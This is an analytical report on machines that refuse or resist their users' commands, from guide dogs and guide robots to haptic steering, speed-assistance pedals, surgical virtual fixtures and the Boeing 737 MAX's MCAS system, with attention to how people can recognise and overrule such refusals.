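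Another handler regularly overrules her dog on the New York subway. Where a staircase leaves only a narrow strip of platform beside the track, the dog treats the way as unsafe, and she urges it on, although her guide dog school taught her never to do this. She grew up in the city and knows what the dog is objecting to. Her case supports the idea that handlers should be able to overrule a refusal only when they know the reason for it. It also shows that dogs don't always meet the standard in Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, under which a dog should hold back from traffic however strongly its handler urges it on.

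### Training the handler as well as the dog

Handlers learn to interpret a dog's movements partly by feeling small differences in its pull. According to Pilot Dogs, a dog going around something gives a slight tug to one side and soon returns to its line, usually at the same pace. A distracted dog often pulls harder, speeds up and does not come back. The two can feel very similar at first, so on roads without a pavement, Pilot Dogs has new dogs stop before going around an obstacle (*Working Without Sidewalks*, 2023). The handler then knows that the dog is leaving the edge of the road for a reason.

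The meaning of a stop also varies with the handler and dog. One handler whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed had trained her dog to ignore anything lower than two inches, while another's dog stopped at every crack in the pavement. Someone new to either dog would misjudge some of its stops. Trust also takes time. After nine days with her seventh guide dog, one woman said she did not yet trust it with her life.

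Guide dogs get worse at refusing without practice, so Pilot Dogs recommends a drill, ideally once on every walk. At a quiet side road, the handler waits until a car is about to pull in front of her, then says "forward". The dog should disobey. She praises it if it does, and checks it with the handle if it moves. Too much of this drill can make a dog "stick" at kerbs when the road is clear. If that happens, she stops the drill for a few days.

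A handler who overrules her dog can also train the refusal away by accident. If she habitually steps out as she gives the command, or pushes the dog forward with the harness, it learns that she wants instant obedience and that judging the traffic is no longer its job.

Handlers also use stopping as a signal. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on errors explains that dogs learn that an abrupt stop by the handler, without the word "halt", means they have made a mistake. Pilot Dogs tells handlers to presume the dog was at fault if they bump into something and are unsure who was to blame. When the dog reacts to traffic, handlers presume it was right. Both rules push the dog towards caution, which makes sense because a needless stop takes a few seconds and a missed car could kill.

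But the way may be unsafe even when the dog doesn't refuse to go forward. Only two of 17 handlers were confident their dog would steer them clear of overhead obstacles such as branches. A trainer said dogs misjudge quiet electric cars that approach fast or from far away. Pilot Dogs warns its students that a correct response to traffic "can never be guaranteed".

### Robots on the end of the handle

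Robot guides so far copy a guide dog's handle more closely than they copy its ability to refuse. *See Spot Guide* (2024), a project to adapt Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot with the help of a guide-dog handler, compares the robot's abilities with a dog's and lists intelligent disobedience only as "possible". Several other robots stop or swerve when an instruction would cause a collision, but their designers focused much more on avoiding the collision than on what the person would understand.

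Summer, a robot that Hwang and colleagues built in 2022, has a guide-dog handle with two wireless buttons. Pressing the button for a right turn makes the program favour paths that lead right, but does not force it to take one. If an obstacle enters a zone directly in front, the robot's forward speed drops to zero. The user would feel that stop much as she would feel a dog's. But if the robot doesn't turn after she presses a button, she cannot tell whether the way is blocked or the press failed to register.

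In *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023), the program predicts where both the robot and the person would be after each of ten possible moves, such as a step forward or a sidestep. It rules out any move that would bring either of them into contact with something, and the robot chooses from the rest. A user who has said "go straight" may therefore feel a sidestep, with no separate signal that the robot has rejected a step forward.

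In *Seeing-Eye Quadruped Navigation with Force Responsive Locomotion Control*, DeFazio, Hirota and Zhang (2023) let the user steer a robot guide by tugging. The robot estimates the force from its motion and joint sensors, and a tug to the left or right at a junction selects the next corridor. The robot avoids nearby obstacles by itself, but the researchers leave the ability to reject a user's unsafe choice of direction for future work.

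*Force-Compliance MPC and Robot-User CBFs for Interactive Navigation and User-Robot Safety* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest override. HexGuide, a six-legged robot with a rigid cane, turns the user's push into a desired velocity, then looks for a velocity close to it that keeps both the robot and the person a safe distance from every obstacle. If it cannot protect both, it prioritizes the person. In one test, the user kept pushing straight ahead while the robot steered around two rows of obstacles. She would have felt the cane move sideways against her push, but a steering fault could feel the same.

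| Robot | People involved | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer (Hwang and colleagues) | Interviews with five handlers and three trainers; blindfolded walkers | Guiding indoors | Avoided obstacles at 0.7 metres per second |
| AlienGo (Kim and colleagues) | Three visually impaired and six sighted people provided walking data | Simulated walks with and without the filter | At the best settings, collisions per walk fell from 8.20 to 0.04 with ideal sensors and from 3.96 to 1.48 with noisy ones |
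| Unitree A1 (DeFazio and colleagues) | Four robotics researchers; one blindfolded demonstration | One left and one right tug per trial | Detected both tugs in all 10 trials by an experienced user and in 70% of 30 by beginners |
| HexGuide (Fan and colleagues) | A user holding the cane | Pushing steadily towards obstacles | 24 of 24 trials succeeded, compared with 10 of 24 for the weakest alternative |

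These results show that robots can protect a person from some of her instructions. The gap between the results with ideal and noisy sensors in Kim and colleagues' simulation suggests how much that protection depends on what the robot can detect.

### Proposals for disobedient guides

Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed in 2021 that a guide robot should do more than filter out collisions. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, summarises their model in five steps:

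1. Hold a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. Work out what the handler wants now.
3. Infer how she plans to achieve it.
4. Check whether that plan conflicts with either goal.
5. If it does, mediate by proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command.

In the third step, the robot does more than trainers expect of a dog. In Mirsky's example, the handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself, but the robot recognises that the route leads to a crossing she cannot manage and proposes another way.

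The further ahead a robot guide plans, the more it needs words to explain a refusal, because motion alone would convey a distant danger very badly. A guide dog's refusal makes sense to its handler because the danger is within reach of her foot or hand, or close enough to hear. If a robot stopped at a harmless corner because of a crossing three streets away, she would search, find nothing and reasonably conclude that it had made a mistake.

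Slavkovik and colleagues require a machine to give its reasons whenever it refuses. A real guide dog would not meet this requirement, since its handler has to discover the reason for herself, which works only because she has trained for it.

### If the robot is wrong

A blind user often cannot check why a robot has refused to go forward, so a faulty sensor could stop her unnecessarily, and she might not find out even afterwards. If the robot stops at a kerb and she hears no car, she might not be able to tell whether the sensor is wrong or an electric car is passing too quietly for her to hear.

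One reply is that guide-dog handlers already cope with this problem. They check what they can by touch and hearing, and a robot could copy the dog's response to "Let's go" by leading the user up to whatever it has detected. If it had detected a wall by mistake, she would soon find out. But handlers tolerate a dog's mistakes because they know what to expect from dogs. One woman who was hit by a drunk driver while working with her first dog said that the accident was partly her own fault and not the dog's. Hwang and colleagues warn that people may lack this intuitive understanding of robots, and one handler doubted that she could ever trust a robot.

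The robot could also say what it has detected. *From Woofs to Words* (2026) works towards guide robots that talk, and most of the handlers in the 2024 interviews wanted more information about their surroundings than a dog can give. A message such as "car approaching" tells the user what to listen for, though it does not prove that the robot is right, because it comes from the same sensors that made the robot stop. The user also has to hear the car over the robot's footsteps, so the quieter walking that *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025) aims for would help.

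Finally, the user could overrule the robot. Several handlers told Hwang and colleagues that they would need to keep authority over it. Blind participants in *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of navigation robots, saw the robot as supporting their decisions instead of overriding them. In *Robot-Assisted Group Tours for Blind People* (2026), where the robot followed a tour guide and took no instructions from its user, one participant wanted to move it closer to the guide.

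Letting the user always overrule the robot would be dangerous at a kerb, but the robot could respond differently to different hazards. When it detects traffic, it could keep refusing for a few seconds, because a moving car is hard for her to verify and a false alarm would only delay her briefly. When it detects a wall, it could give way once she has checked with her hand, since a false detection could otherwise block her indefinitely. If it still refused at the kerb long after any car should have passed, she would have good reason to suspect a fault.

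None of these robot studies measured how well users can tell a refusal from a fault. In nine of the 30 beginners' trials in the tugging experiment, the robot missed at least one tug, so a new user whose tug had no effect would have more reason to suspect a missed instruction than a refusal. She would probably tug again, harder, and a robot that was refusing would need to do something other than stand still in response.

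## Steering wheels, pedals and surgical tools that push back

When a guide dog refuses a command, its handler feels it through the harness handle almost at once. A driver can feel a car oppose her steering just as quickly if a motor turns the wheel while she is holding it, and she can respond by turning it back.

In haptic shared control, a person and a motor can both move the same control, and its position remains the direct input to the vehicle or robot (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011, *Haptic shared control*). By contrast, in a wheelchair that blends commands, the stick can be fully forward while the chair creeps along. A car with haptic shared control follows the steering wheel, whether the driver or the motor turned it. The driver feels the wheel move when the motor turns it, and if she holds it still, the motor has no effect on the steering.

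As long as the steering motor is weaker than the driver, she can overpower it by pushing harder, so the car overrides her only as far as she gives way. She can also relax and let the motor steer, or help it turn the wheel. Some of this happens by reflex, before she has thought about it.

### A spring between two angles

Most designs imitate a spring. Griffiths and Gillespie, whose 2005 experiments Abbink and colleagues review, described virtual springs that tie the steering wheel to a "home" angle, which moves as the software works out where the car should go:

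torque = stiffness × (machine's angle − person's angle)

Suppose the stiffness is 4 newton-metres (N·m) per radian and the two angles are 0.25 radian apart, or about 14°. The motor then applies 1 N·m. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, the driver feels about 5 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. She has to push back just as hard to hold the wheel still, and if she relaxes, it turns 14° to the machine's angle. A force-feedback joystick can work the same way.

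| Stiffness (N·m per radian) | Force at the rim when the angles are 14° apart | How far a push of about 5 N holds the wheel from the machine's angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 N | 57° |
| 4 | 5.3 N | 14° |
| 16 | 21 N | 3.6° |
| 38 | 50 N | 1.5° |

Stiffness therefore determines both how strongly the driver feels the disagreement and how hard she must work to overrule the car, so a designer who uses this law cannot make the resistance both unmistakable and easy to overcome. Griffiths and Gillespie describe a related conflict, in which a driver may struggle to overpower a stiff spring but a weak one lets disturbances push the car off course. Abbink and colleagues complain that none of the user studies with a fixed stiffness explained the choice, and that trial and error seems to be the usual method. Years later, in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, Zwaan,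 Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) found guidelines for tuning the torques but still none for the stiffness.

A driver cannot tell from a single push how stiff the spring is. A weak spring and a large disagreement (4 N·m per radian and 14°) produce the same 5 newtons as a strong spring and a small disagreement (16 N·m per radian and 3.6°). A similar ambiguity hides the machine's command from the user of a blended wheelchair. But a driver can gauge the spring's stiffness by turning the wheel 3° further from the machine's angle, which adds about 1 newton with the weak spring and more than 4 with the strong one. Drivers may not notice this difference while steering through traffic.

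Stiffness can also change during a drive. In Abbink and colleagues' lane-keeping system, it rose as the car approached the edge of the lane, so a driver could feel how urgent the correction was and which way to steer. The drawback is that the driver has to push hardest when the software rates the danger highest, even if the software is wrong.

Another design, for aircraft, is based on horse riding. In "loose rein" mode, the control is stiff around the machine's preferred position and the machine mostly leads. If the pilot keeps pushing firmly, the system can switch to "tight rein" mode, where the control is softer and the pilot mostly leads. This is a promising way to let someone contest a machine's resistance, because a pilot who has insisted once does not have to push against the same force for the rest of the manoeuvre.

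Force can also confuse people when the control's position is only part of the command. With a haptic flight director, an automatic controller sends commands to the aircraft while the pilot keeps the stick centred, and the pilot feels those commands as disturbances to resist. If the pilot moves the stick, that adds a second command to the controller's. Abbink and colleagues argue that pilots will find it hard to tell when and how to disagree, because they cannot tell what the controller is commanding.

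### When guidance helps and when it gets in the way

Drivers usually steer better with a guiding force when it pushes the way they intend to go. In simulator experiments, Griffiths and Gillespie's system improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' eyes by about 29%. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of touch signals in autonomous cars, summarises another experiment, in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact. The hit rate was 15.2% with haptic shared control and 21.2% without it.

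Griffiths and Gillespie also put obstacles in the middle of the car's programmed path. To avoid them, drivers had to steer against the spring, which kept pulling the car back into its lane. They worked harder and hit more obstacles than drivers with no guidance, even though the researchers had kept the spring weak enough to allow lane changes. The software only computed a path along the lane and had no information about what the driver wanted, so the spring's pull was not a refusal to change lanes. But the result shows that resistance can lead to collisions when the machine is wrong and the person has little time.

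Later designers tried to reduce the conflict. In one system, the software monitored the road and the driver's force on the wheel, and if the driver pushed firmly enough, it began guiding the car into the next lane. Drivers felt as if they were pushing the car over a small hill, which became less steep if they used the turn signal. The resistance gives a driver who is drifting by accident a chance to notice, and a driver who means to change lanes can overcome it with one push.

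Another system removed the conflict by resisting only the dangerous choice. When an object suddenly appeared ahead, the motor reduced the stiffness around the steering angle that led straight into it. In the most urgent cases the stiffness became negative, so the wheel tended to turn left or right and the driver had to use force to keep it straight. Once the driver chose a side, the motor helped steer that way. With the system, drivers in a simulator crashed less often, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner.

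Of these designs, the wheel that is unstable only in the middle comes closest to a refusal the driver can recognise, because it signals that straight ahead is wrong and that left and right are both acceptable. An ordinary spring pulls the driver towards the machine's choice, so she cannot tell whether the machine is rejecting her path or only favouring another. But the experiment measured crashes and reactions, and drivers could see the object, so it does not show that they understood the wheel's behaviour by touch.

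A designer can also leave the wheel free most of the time. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, compared continuous guidance with guidance that began only when the car strayed outside a band around the middle of the lane. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* describes a similar comparison. Both kinds of guidance improved lane keeping, but drivers with continuous guidance went 7 km/h faster on average than drivers without any, which offset some of the safety benefit. Drivers who were guided only outside the band did not speed up significantly.

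The band probably suits refusal better too, because a driver can tell that something has changed when a normally free wheel pushes. With constant nudging, there is no obvious moment when guidance becomes an objection.

### What drivers make of a wheel that fights them

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked 24 drivers about a simulated car that steered towards a collision. The car drove at 50 km/h along a country road, overtaking slower traffic. It followed a recorded path, which in every automated drive led into the side of a motorcycle. No alarm sounded, but the researchers had told participants beforehand that the system might make dangerous mistakes and that they would need to intervene.

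Each person made four drives with haptic shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, the car gave up the steering completely whenever the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m, then gradually took it back after the driver had stopped pushing for a second. With haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure, used less peak force and kept a longer time to collision. The researchers deliberately kept both systems simple, without features such as takeover alarms, so the comparison may not apply to cars on sale.

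George and colleagues also calculated how much each driver and the car fought over the wheel:

conflict = −(driver's torque × machine's torque)

They counted only torques above 0.2 N·m. If the driver pushes left with 1.5 N·m while the motor pushes right with 1 N·m, the conflict is 1.5. If she pushes twice as hard, the conflict doubles. After each drive, participants rated several statements from 1 to 10. The more conflict there was, the less they agreed that the car had understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). This was the only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings that was confirmed, but a result that strong would be unlikely to appear by chance among 15 tests.

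The car followed the same recorded path whatever the driver did, so it had not understood anyone's intentions. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning could make drivers feel understood by a car that does not adapt to them. That should worry anyone designing a refusal, because a gentle wheel could give the same impression while the car was heading for a motorcycle.

The result also suggests how drivers would misread a refusal. If they take strong resistance to mean that the car has misunderstood them, they will push harder to make their intention clear, when they should be checking the road. This is an inference, because the car in the experiment never refused anything and the questionnaire did not ask about refusal.

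An exploratory analysis found that drivers using haptic shared control reported feeling more in control after drives in which they fought the wheel more, perhaps because they had pushed and won. But one participant felt less responsible when the wheel seemed to force certain moves. If that reaction is common, resistance could weaken a driver's sense that she decides the outcome, even though she is still legally responsible for it.

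### When the guidance stops

A driver who has grown used to a guiding force may steer badly when it disappears. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people in a racing simulator. Participants steered while the computer controlled the speed. Everyone drove eight laps without help, then 25 training laps and, after a ten-minute break, another eight laps without help. One group trained with no guidance, one with full guidance, and one with guidance that the software gradually reduced, faster or slower depending on how well each person drove.

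| Guidance during training | Average score before training | Average score after training | Area driven outside the track afterwards, per completed lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 68 | 64 m² |
| Full | 39 | 63 | 111 m² |
| Gradually reduced | 50 | 87 | 19 m² |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine lap time, accuracy and how much of the lap the driver completed. During training, the group with full guidance reached about 95. Without it, their scores were not significantly different from those of people who had never had guidance. Shen and colleagues think the group with full guidance ran so far off the track because the sudden change confused them and made them turn too late.

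Full guidance in this experiment was much stronger than a spring the driver can overpower. The motor measured the force of her hands and applied an equal force in the opposite direction, so her pushing ideally had no effect on the wheel. It also removed the centring force that a driver normally feels from the tyres. As a result, she got little practice at steering or at resisting the guidance over 25 laps.

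The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary guidance causes the same problem, but it does show that good results with a machine's help are little guide to what a person can do alone. This matters when a driver overrules a car, because after forcing it off its chosen path the driver has to steer the new one, perhaps with no guidance. De Winter and Dodou, in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, accept that shared control makes steering more accurate in simulators, but question whether such benefits are what matters for road safety.

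### Force in places the person already knows

Force feedback can also make things worse when people know their surroundings. In *A Study of Shared-Control with Force Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Baek, Chang and Ramos (2022) had people in virtual-reality headsets steer a simulated humanoid robot on wheels by leaning. The software could push sideways on the operator's torso as the robot approached an obstacle, turn the robot by itself, or do both.

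Five men drove courses they had already learned, five times with each kind of help. On the course with moving obstacles, they had four collisions in 25 trials with no help, five with the push alone and eight with the push and automatic turns together. The one extra collision with the push alone could easily be chance, and the evidence against the combined help is only a little stronger. Most participants preferred no help. They had already worked out the best route, and the push resisted movements they had chosen deliberately.

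The result was reversed when seven men drove unfamiliar courses. On a dimly lit course, collisions fell from 0.71 per trial with no help to 0.17 with both kinds of help, with 35 trials in each condition.

A user's familiarity with a task is a reason for the machine to resist less. A wheelchair user going through her own kitchen door for the thousandth time probably doesn't need the chair to push her away from the frame, and if it does so every time, she may stop paying attention to the pushes that matter.

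The combined version also suggests that force is a good way to warn the operator before the robot overrides him. When the robot turned by itself without pushing the operator, people could not tell in advance what it was going to do. In the combined version, Baek and colleagues made the push begin 25% further from the obstacle than the automatic turn, so the operator felt which way the robot was about to go and could resist the push if he disagreed. They report that people understood the robot's intention intuitively, but they measured driving and workload, not understanding.

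### How hard a car may resist

Rules for steering assistance limit the force a driver needs to overrule it. The version of UN Regulation No. 79 in the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) requires that the driver be able to overrule any steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. The regulations call this "override", meaning that the driver overrides the car. For lane keeping and brief corrective steering, the effort needed must not exceed 50 newtons. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that control steering and speed together, sets the same limit in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and gives the driver's input priority while she is overruling the system.

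The legal limit of fifty newtons is roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, it produces a torque of 9.5 N·m, nearly fifty times the torque at which George and colleagues' traded control gave way. With a stiffness of 4 N·m per radian, the driver's and the car's intended wheel angles would have to differ by 136° before the force reached the limit. The law therefore gives designers a lot of freedom. It also sets no minimum, so a car may resist too weakly for the driver to notice.

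A healthy adult with both hands on the wheel can overcome a force of 50 newtons, the legal limit, but someone with arthritis or one weak arm may not be able to hold the wheel against that force through a bend. A car that complies with the law could therefore still resist more strongly than some drivers can overcome.

Australia's version of Regulation No. 79 also requires a car to show that it is intervening. A warning light must come on as soon as corrective steering starts and stay on for at least a second. If the correction is based on lane markings and lasts more than 10 seconds in a passenger car, the car must also make a sound. It must also do so if it corrects again within three minutes and the driver does not steer. These signals show the driver that the car is acting, which a slight push might not, but they don't show what it has detected.

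### A pedal that pushes back

An accelerator pedal can push in only one direction, so its resistance is simpler to interpret. For the same reason, a pedal too stiff to press prevents the driver from speeding up, whereas a very stiff steering wheel still steers the car automatically.

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which reacts when the driver exceeds the speed limit. According to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, manufacturers can choose a delayed sound, a delayed vibration, an accelerator pedal that gently pushes the driver's foot back, or software that reduces the car's speed. The driver can override either of the last two by pressing the accelerator slightly harder. The law requires that drivers be able to override every version and switch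 it off for the rest of the journey, according to ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*.

The pedal pushes back when the driver exceeds the speed limit the car has detected, and a display shows that limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the car to show this "perceived speed limit" whenever the driver is above it. If the pedal pushes back at 65 km/h and the display shows 50, she can compare that with the last road sign. If the sign said 70, she knows the car is wrong and has good reason to press through. Together, the pedal and display convey all four things that a resisting machine should: that it is resisting, what it is resisting, why, and how to object.

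The regulation also distinguishes some conditions that a push would leave ambiguous. A constant light indicates a fault, but it can still be ambiguous because manufacturers may also use it to show that the driver has switched the system off. If the car cannot determine the limit, it must use a different signal, and it must show any assumed limit with a question mark.

In its response to the draft regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) called for stricter rules requiring manufacturers to use either the pedal that pushes back or automatic speed control, each with a visual warning. It cited a survey by the carmakers' association ACEA that put the chance of drivers turning off an audible warning at 90%. People who turn off an annoying signal miss every later warning. ETSC also wanted drivers to have to perform a sequence of actions to switch the system off, so that they would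 not confuse this with overruling it for a moment. People should likewise be able to overrule one of a robot's refusals without turning off all the later ones.

Manufacturers have to report how much of the time or distance people drive within the speed limit the car detects, how much they drive while overriding it, and how long each type of assistance stays switched on. Those figures could show whether drivers tolerate a pedal better than a sound, but not whether a driver who pressed harder had noticed that the car was wrong or was just in a hurry.

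### Walls for a surgeon's hand

In robotic surgery, an engineer may not want the operator to be able to override the robot by pushing harder. A virtual fixture is a software-defined boundary that a robot enforces by pushing back, usually to keep a tool out of a forbidden region. Rosenberg proposed the idea in 1993, and his first version used rigid planes that an operator could not cross. He also tried softer surfaces, and Abbink and colleagues report that one of them improved operators' performance by up to 70%. That figure measures how well operators did a task, so it does not show whether they could tell when a surface was wrong.

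A simple wall is a spring that works on one side only:

force = stiffness × distance past the boundary

The force is zero until the tool reaches the boundary. Suppose a surgeon is cutting bone with a tool on a robot arm, and the boundary is set at the end of the planned cut, 5 mm from a nerve. If the stiffness is 2 newtons per millimetre, she can cut 1 mm too far with 2 newtons, hardly more than the weight of a large apple, and might not notice. At 50 newtons per millimetre, the same error takes 50 newtons, the most force that a car's steering assistance may require from a driver, and in practice this stops her hand.

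The wall is more precise than a steering spring. The surgeon moves freely until she meets resistance at one exact place, while a driver feels a pull towards a path she cannot see. A surgeon who drew up or checked the plan also knows why the wall is there. Like the tiling robot's refusal, the wall enforces a decision that the person can look up.

To object, the surgeon has to stop and change the plan, which is slower than pushing through. But a slip of the hand can produce as much force as a deliberate push, so a wall that gave way to force would fail against the accidents it is meant to prevent. Changing the plan takes a separate, deliberate act. It also removes the reason for the resistance, so the tool does not stop her again a second later.

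A rigid wall works badly in the wrong place. If the patient's leg shifted without the robot's sensors detecting it, the wall would no longer match the bone but would feel just as firm. A surgeon who trusted it could stop short of diseased tissue or cut where she had planned not to. Changing the plan would not help, because only its alignment with the patient would be wrong. She would have to notice the mismatch herself and realign the robot, or put the tool aside and finish by hand.

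Slavkovik and colleagues would let a surgeon overrule a machine that rates her approach as too risky. A surgeon who can change the plan during the operation can do this, but slowly, which is acceptable when the patient is stable. If the patient suddenly starts to bleed behind the wall, the surgeon needs a faster way to remove the wall, preferably one she can't trigger by leaning on the tool.

### Direction and strength without a reason

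A driver who feels the steering wheel pull left with a force of 5 newtons can tell the direction and rough strength of the pull, but not its cause. There may be a motorcycle in her blind spot, or the camera may have mistaken a line of tar for a lane marking. The pull may come from a soft tyre or a sloping road rather than the software. Australia's version of Regulation No. 79 also counts an increase in steering force as a warning that the steering has a fault.

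More force would not make the reason clearer. George and colleagues found no significant link between conflict over the wheel and how well drivers thought they understood the car. In written comments, participants said that gentle forces helped them follow what the car was about to do and that strong ones felt intrusive. A vibration with a single meaning, such as the stick shaker that warns a pilot of a stall, avoids some of the confusion but does not indicate a direction.

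The person usually has to learn the reason for the push some other way. In *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Vreugdenhil paired the force on the wheel with a visual display. A number on the dashboard explains the speed pedal's resistance, and a plan the surgeon has already seen explains the wall her tool meets. A driver can often see the reason through the windscreen. If the hazard is in her blind spot, she has only the push, and she will probably push back if she thinks the car has misunderstood her.

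## The Boeing 737 MAX, an override the pilots had not been told about

On 29 October 2018, the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 did not know that their Boeing 737 MAX had software that could lower its nose while they were pulling it up. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), acted on a false sensor reading. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, MCAS acted on another false reading aboard Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed with 157 people on board.

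### A warning, then a push

Pilots had long known two more recognisable signals, the stick shaker and the stick pusher. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes so steep that the wings lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose. As a stall approaches, the stick shaker, a motor with an off-centre weight, vibrates the control column in the pilot's hands. Some airliners also have a stick pusher, which moves the column forward if the angle keeps rising.

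The stick shaker and stick pusher together form a graded override. The vibration comes first, so a pilot who then feels the column move forward already knows why. The pusher also moves the column in the direction the pilot should have moved it. Pilots learn to recognise both signals and to disconnect a pusher that acts by mistake. The 737 MAX has a stick shaker but no pusher.

### How MCAS worked

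The MAX's larger engines tended to lift its nose at steep angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to counter this and to make the aircraft handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training, according to the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610 (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019). Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.

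Unlike a stick pusher, MCAS did not move the column. It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail that pilots adjust, or "trim", so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the column. The original version worked as follows:

1. On each flight, one of two computers ran MCAS, using the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side of the aircraft.
2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and that one sensor gave too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to lower the nose. It moved at 0.27° per second, so the maximum of 2.5° took just over nine seconds.
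3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels.
4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

Boeing assumed that pilots would hold the switches until the aircraft was fully back in trim. If they stopped early, each new activation added to what was left of the last one.

On other 737s, pulling the column back cuts off any electric trim that is lowering the nose, so a pilot's natural reaction to runaway trim also stops it. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to act when a pilot had pulled the nose too high. Pulling back therefore did not stop MCAS, even though it was the pilot's most natural way to object.

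To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to cut power to the trim motor with a cutout switch beside the thrust levers. They could then trim by hand, using a wheel on either side of the central console. Both wheels also spin whenever the motor moves the stabilizer, so the pilots could see MCAS acting. But an older function, speed trim, also turns the wheels by itself, most often during take-off and climb. Investigators tried both functions in a simulator and found that MCAS moved the stabilizer in a similar way to speed trim and at the same rate.

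### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

The aircraft's left sensor read about 21° too high. At 6:20:35 a.m., as the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's column began to shake and kept shaking for most of the flight. The displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes.

At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The captain pulled back within two seconds, but the stabilizer kept moving. He called for the flaps to come out again and trimmed the nose up for five seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. MCAS could not act while the flaps were out, but the flight recorder still logged several short bursts of automatic nose-down trim, presumably from speed trim, and these also turned the trim wheel.

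The flaps were fully retracted again at 6:25:27. Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times. The captain trimmed the nose up after each activation, usually for three to seven seconds, and kept control of the aircraft's altitude. The first officer was reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the captain did not tell him about the repeated trimming. At 6:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over.

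At that point the stabilizer stood at 5.4 units on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down. This is what KNKT took from the recorders for the last minute:

| MCAS activated at | For | Stabilizer afterwards | First officer's pull on the column | Nose-up trim in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | Not stated | 1 second |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb (289 N) | 5 seconds |
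| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb (365 N) | 2 seconds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb (414 N) | 2 seconds |
| 6:31:53 | Until the recording ended | Not stated | Not stated | None |

MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of about 24 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. His pull on the control column peaked at 103 lb (458 newtons), more than nine times the most force a car's steering assistance may require of a driver. Aircraft certification rules allow up to 75 lb for short periods with both hands. He said twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain replied that it was OK.

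### A force with no known source

No other machine in these cases resisted a person so strongly, yet neither pilot identified the cause. A column becomes heavy whenever an aircraft is out of trim, whatever the reason. KNKT observes that the crew reacted to the growing force on the column and not to MCAS itself. They pulled and then trimmed, as pilots normally do when the column is heavy. Because trimming also stopped MCAS for five seconds, the problem would have seemed to go away and then come back.

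A person can't recognize an override from physical force, however strong, if they don't know that the system producing it exists. In the Bayesian model of how people infer a robot's goal, a possibility with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and extra force only strengthens the case for explanations the person already has in mind. The pilots could have considered runaway trim, which 737 crews learn to stop from memory with the cutout switches. But their conversion training for the MAX had not repeated that procedure, and MCAS kept stopping, so it did not closely resemble a continuous runaway.

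The night before, another crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. After three bursts of automatic trim, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain decided that the stabilizer was running away and used the switches to cut the power to its motor. When he restored the power, the nose-down trim returned almost immediately, so he cut it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

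That captain overruled MCAS without knowing that it existed, because the switches stop all electric trim, whatever is commanding it. He wrote in his report that the speed trim system, which included MCAS, was "running to the wrong direction", and he suspected that the disagreement between the speed readings was the cause. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had helped by noticing that the aircraft was diving, and the captain knew before take-off that engineers had just replaced the sensor. Even with this help, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

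### The three-second assumption

Boeing had expected pilots to need about three seconds to react to an unintended trim movement. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in September 2019, describes the reasoning. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement from the spinning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, trim it out immediately, and treat it as a runaway if it continued. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

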